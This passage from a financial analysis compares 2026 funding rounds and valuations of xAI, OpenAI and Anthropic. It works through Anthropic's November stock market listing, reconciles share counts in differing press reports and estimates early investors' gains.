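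xAI's income now also depends on Anthropic's. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $32 billion a year, so the rent would take almost half of its revenue. Anthropic was losing money and paid part of its bills from what it raised from investors. If those investors lost confidence, Anthropic could cancel, and SpaceX would have to find another tenant when demand for computing might be falling.

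### The rivals' prices up to December 2026

| Date (2026) | Deal | Amount raised | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion |
| May | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion |
| November | OpenAI | $15 billion | About $1.25 trillion | About $1.25 trillion |
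| November | Anthropic, stock market listing | $81 billion | About $1.4 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |

OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its November round, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion. The reports don't specify whether the valuation includes the new money, but the difference is only about 1 percent. OpenAI had first sought $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, so investors were not accepting every price an AI company asked for.

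Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Will Hobbs, the investment chief at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97.

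Two reports of Anthropic's market value must use different share counts, because the lower value was reported at the higher share price. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the higher closing price, which implies only about 13 billion.

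The missing 5 billion may be staff awards that have not yet become shares. Some may also be Class N shares, which have no votes and belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close. This is the right figure to compare with xAI's $250 billion because both include staff awards.

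The 18 billion shares are about eleven times the number implied by Anthropic's May round, so the company very probably split each share into ten before listing. If so, each share bought for $259.14 in February had become ten shares worth about $970 in total by the first day's close.

| Shares bought in early 2026 | Latest price | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Series E | SpaceX's share price, December 4 | 25% |
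| OpenAI, March round | November round | 45% |
| Anthropic, Series G | First day's close, November 19 | 270% |

OpenAI's gain is an estimate based on its valuations, and it would be somewhat lower if the company issued many shares to staff between those valuations. xAI's gain depends largely on SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

The AI segment grew quickly in 2026, and in the third quarter its revenue passed that of SpaceX's satellite internet business, Gerut reported. Multiplying the quarter's $7.56 billion by four gives about $30 billion a year, so the $250 billion valuation from January would be about eight times revenue. That makes the Series E price look low in hindsight, but the segment had since added Cursor and spent another $40 billion on data centers and equipment. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent would account for half of the third-quarter revenue.
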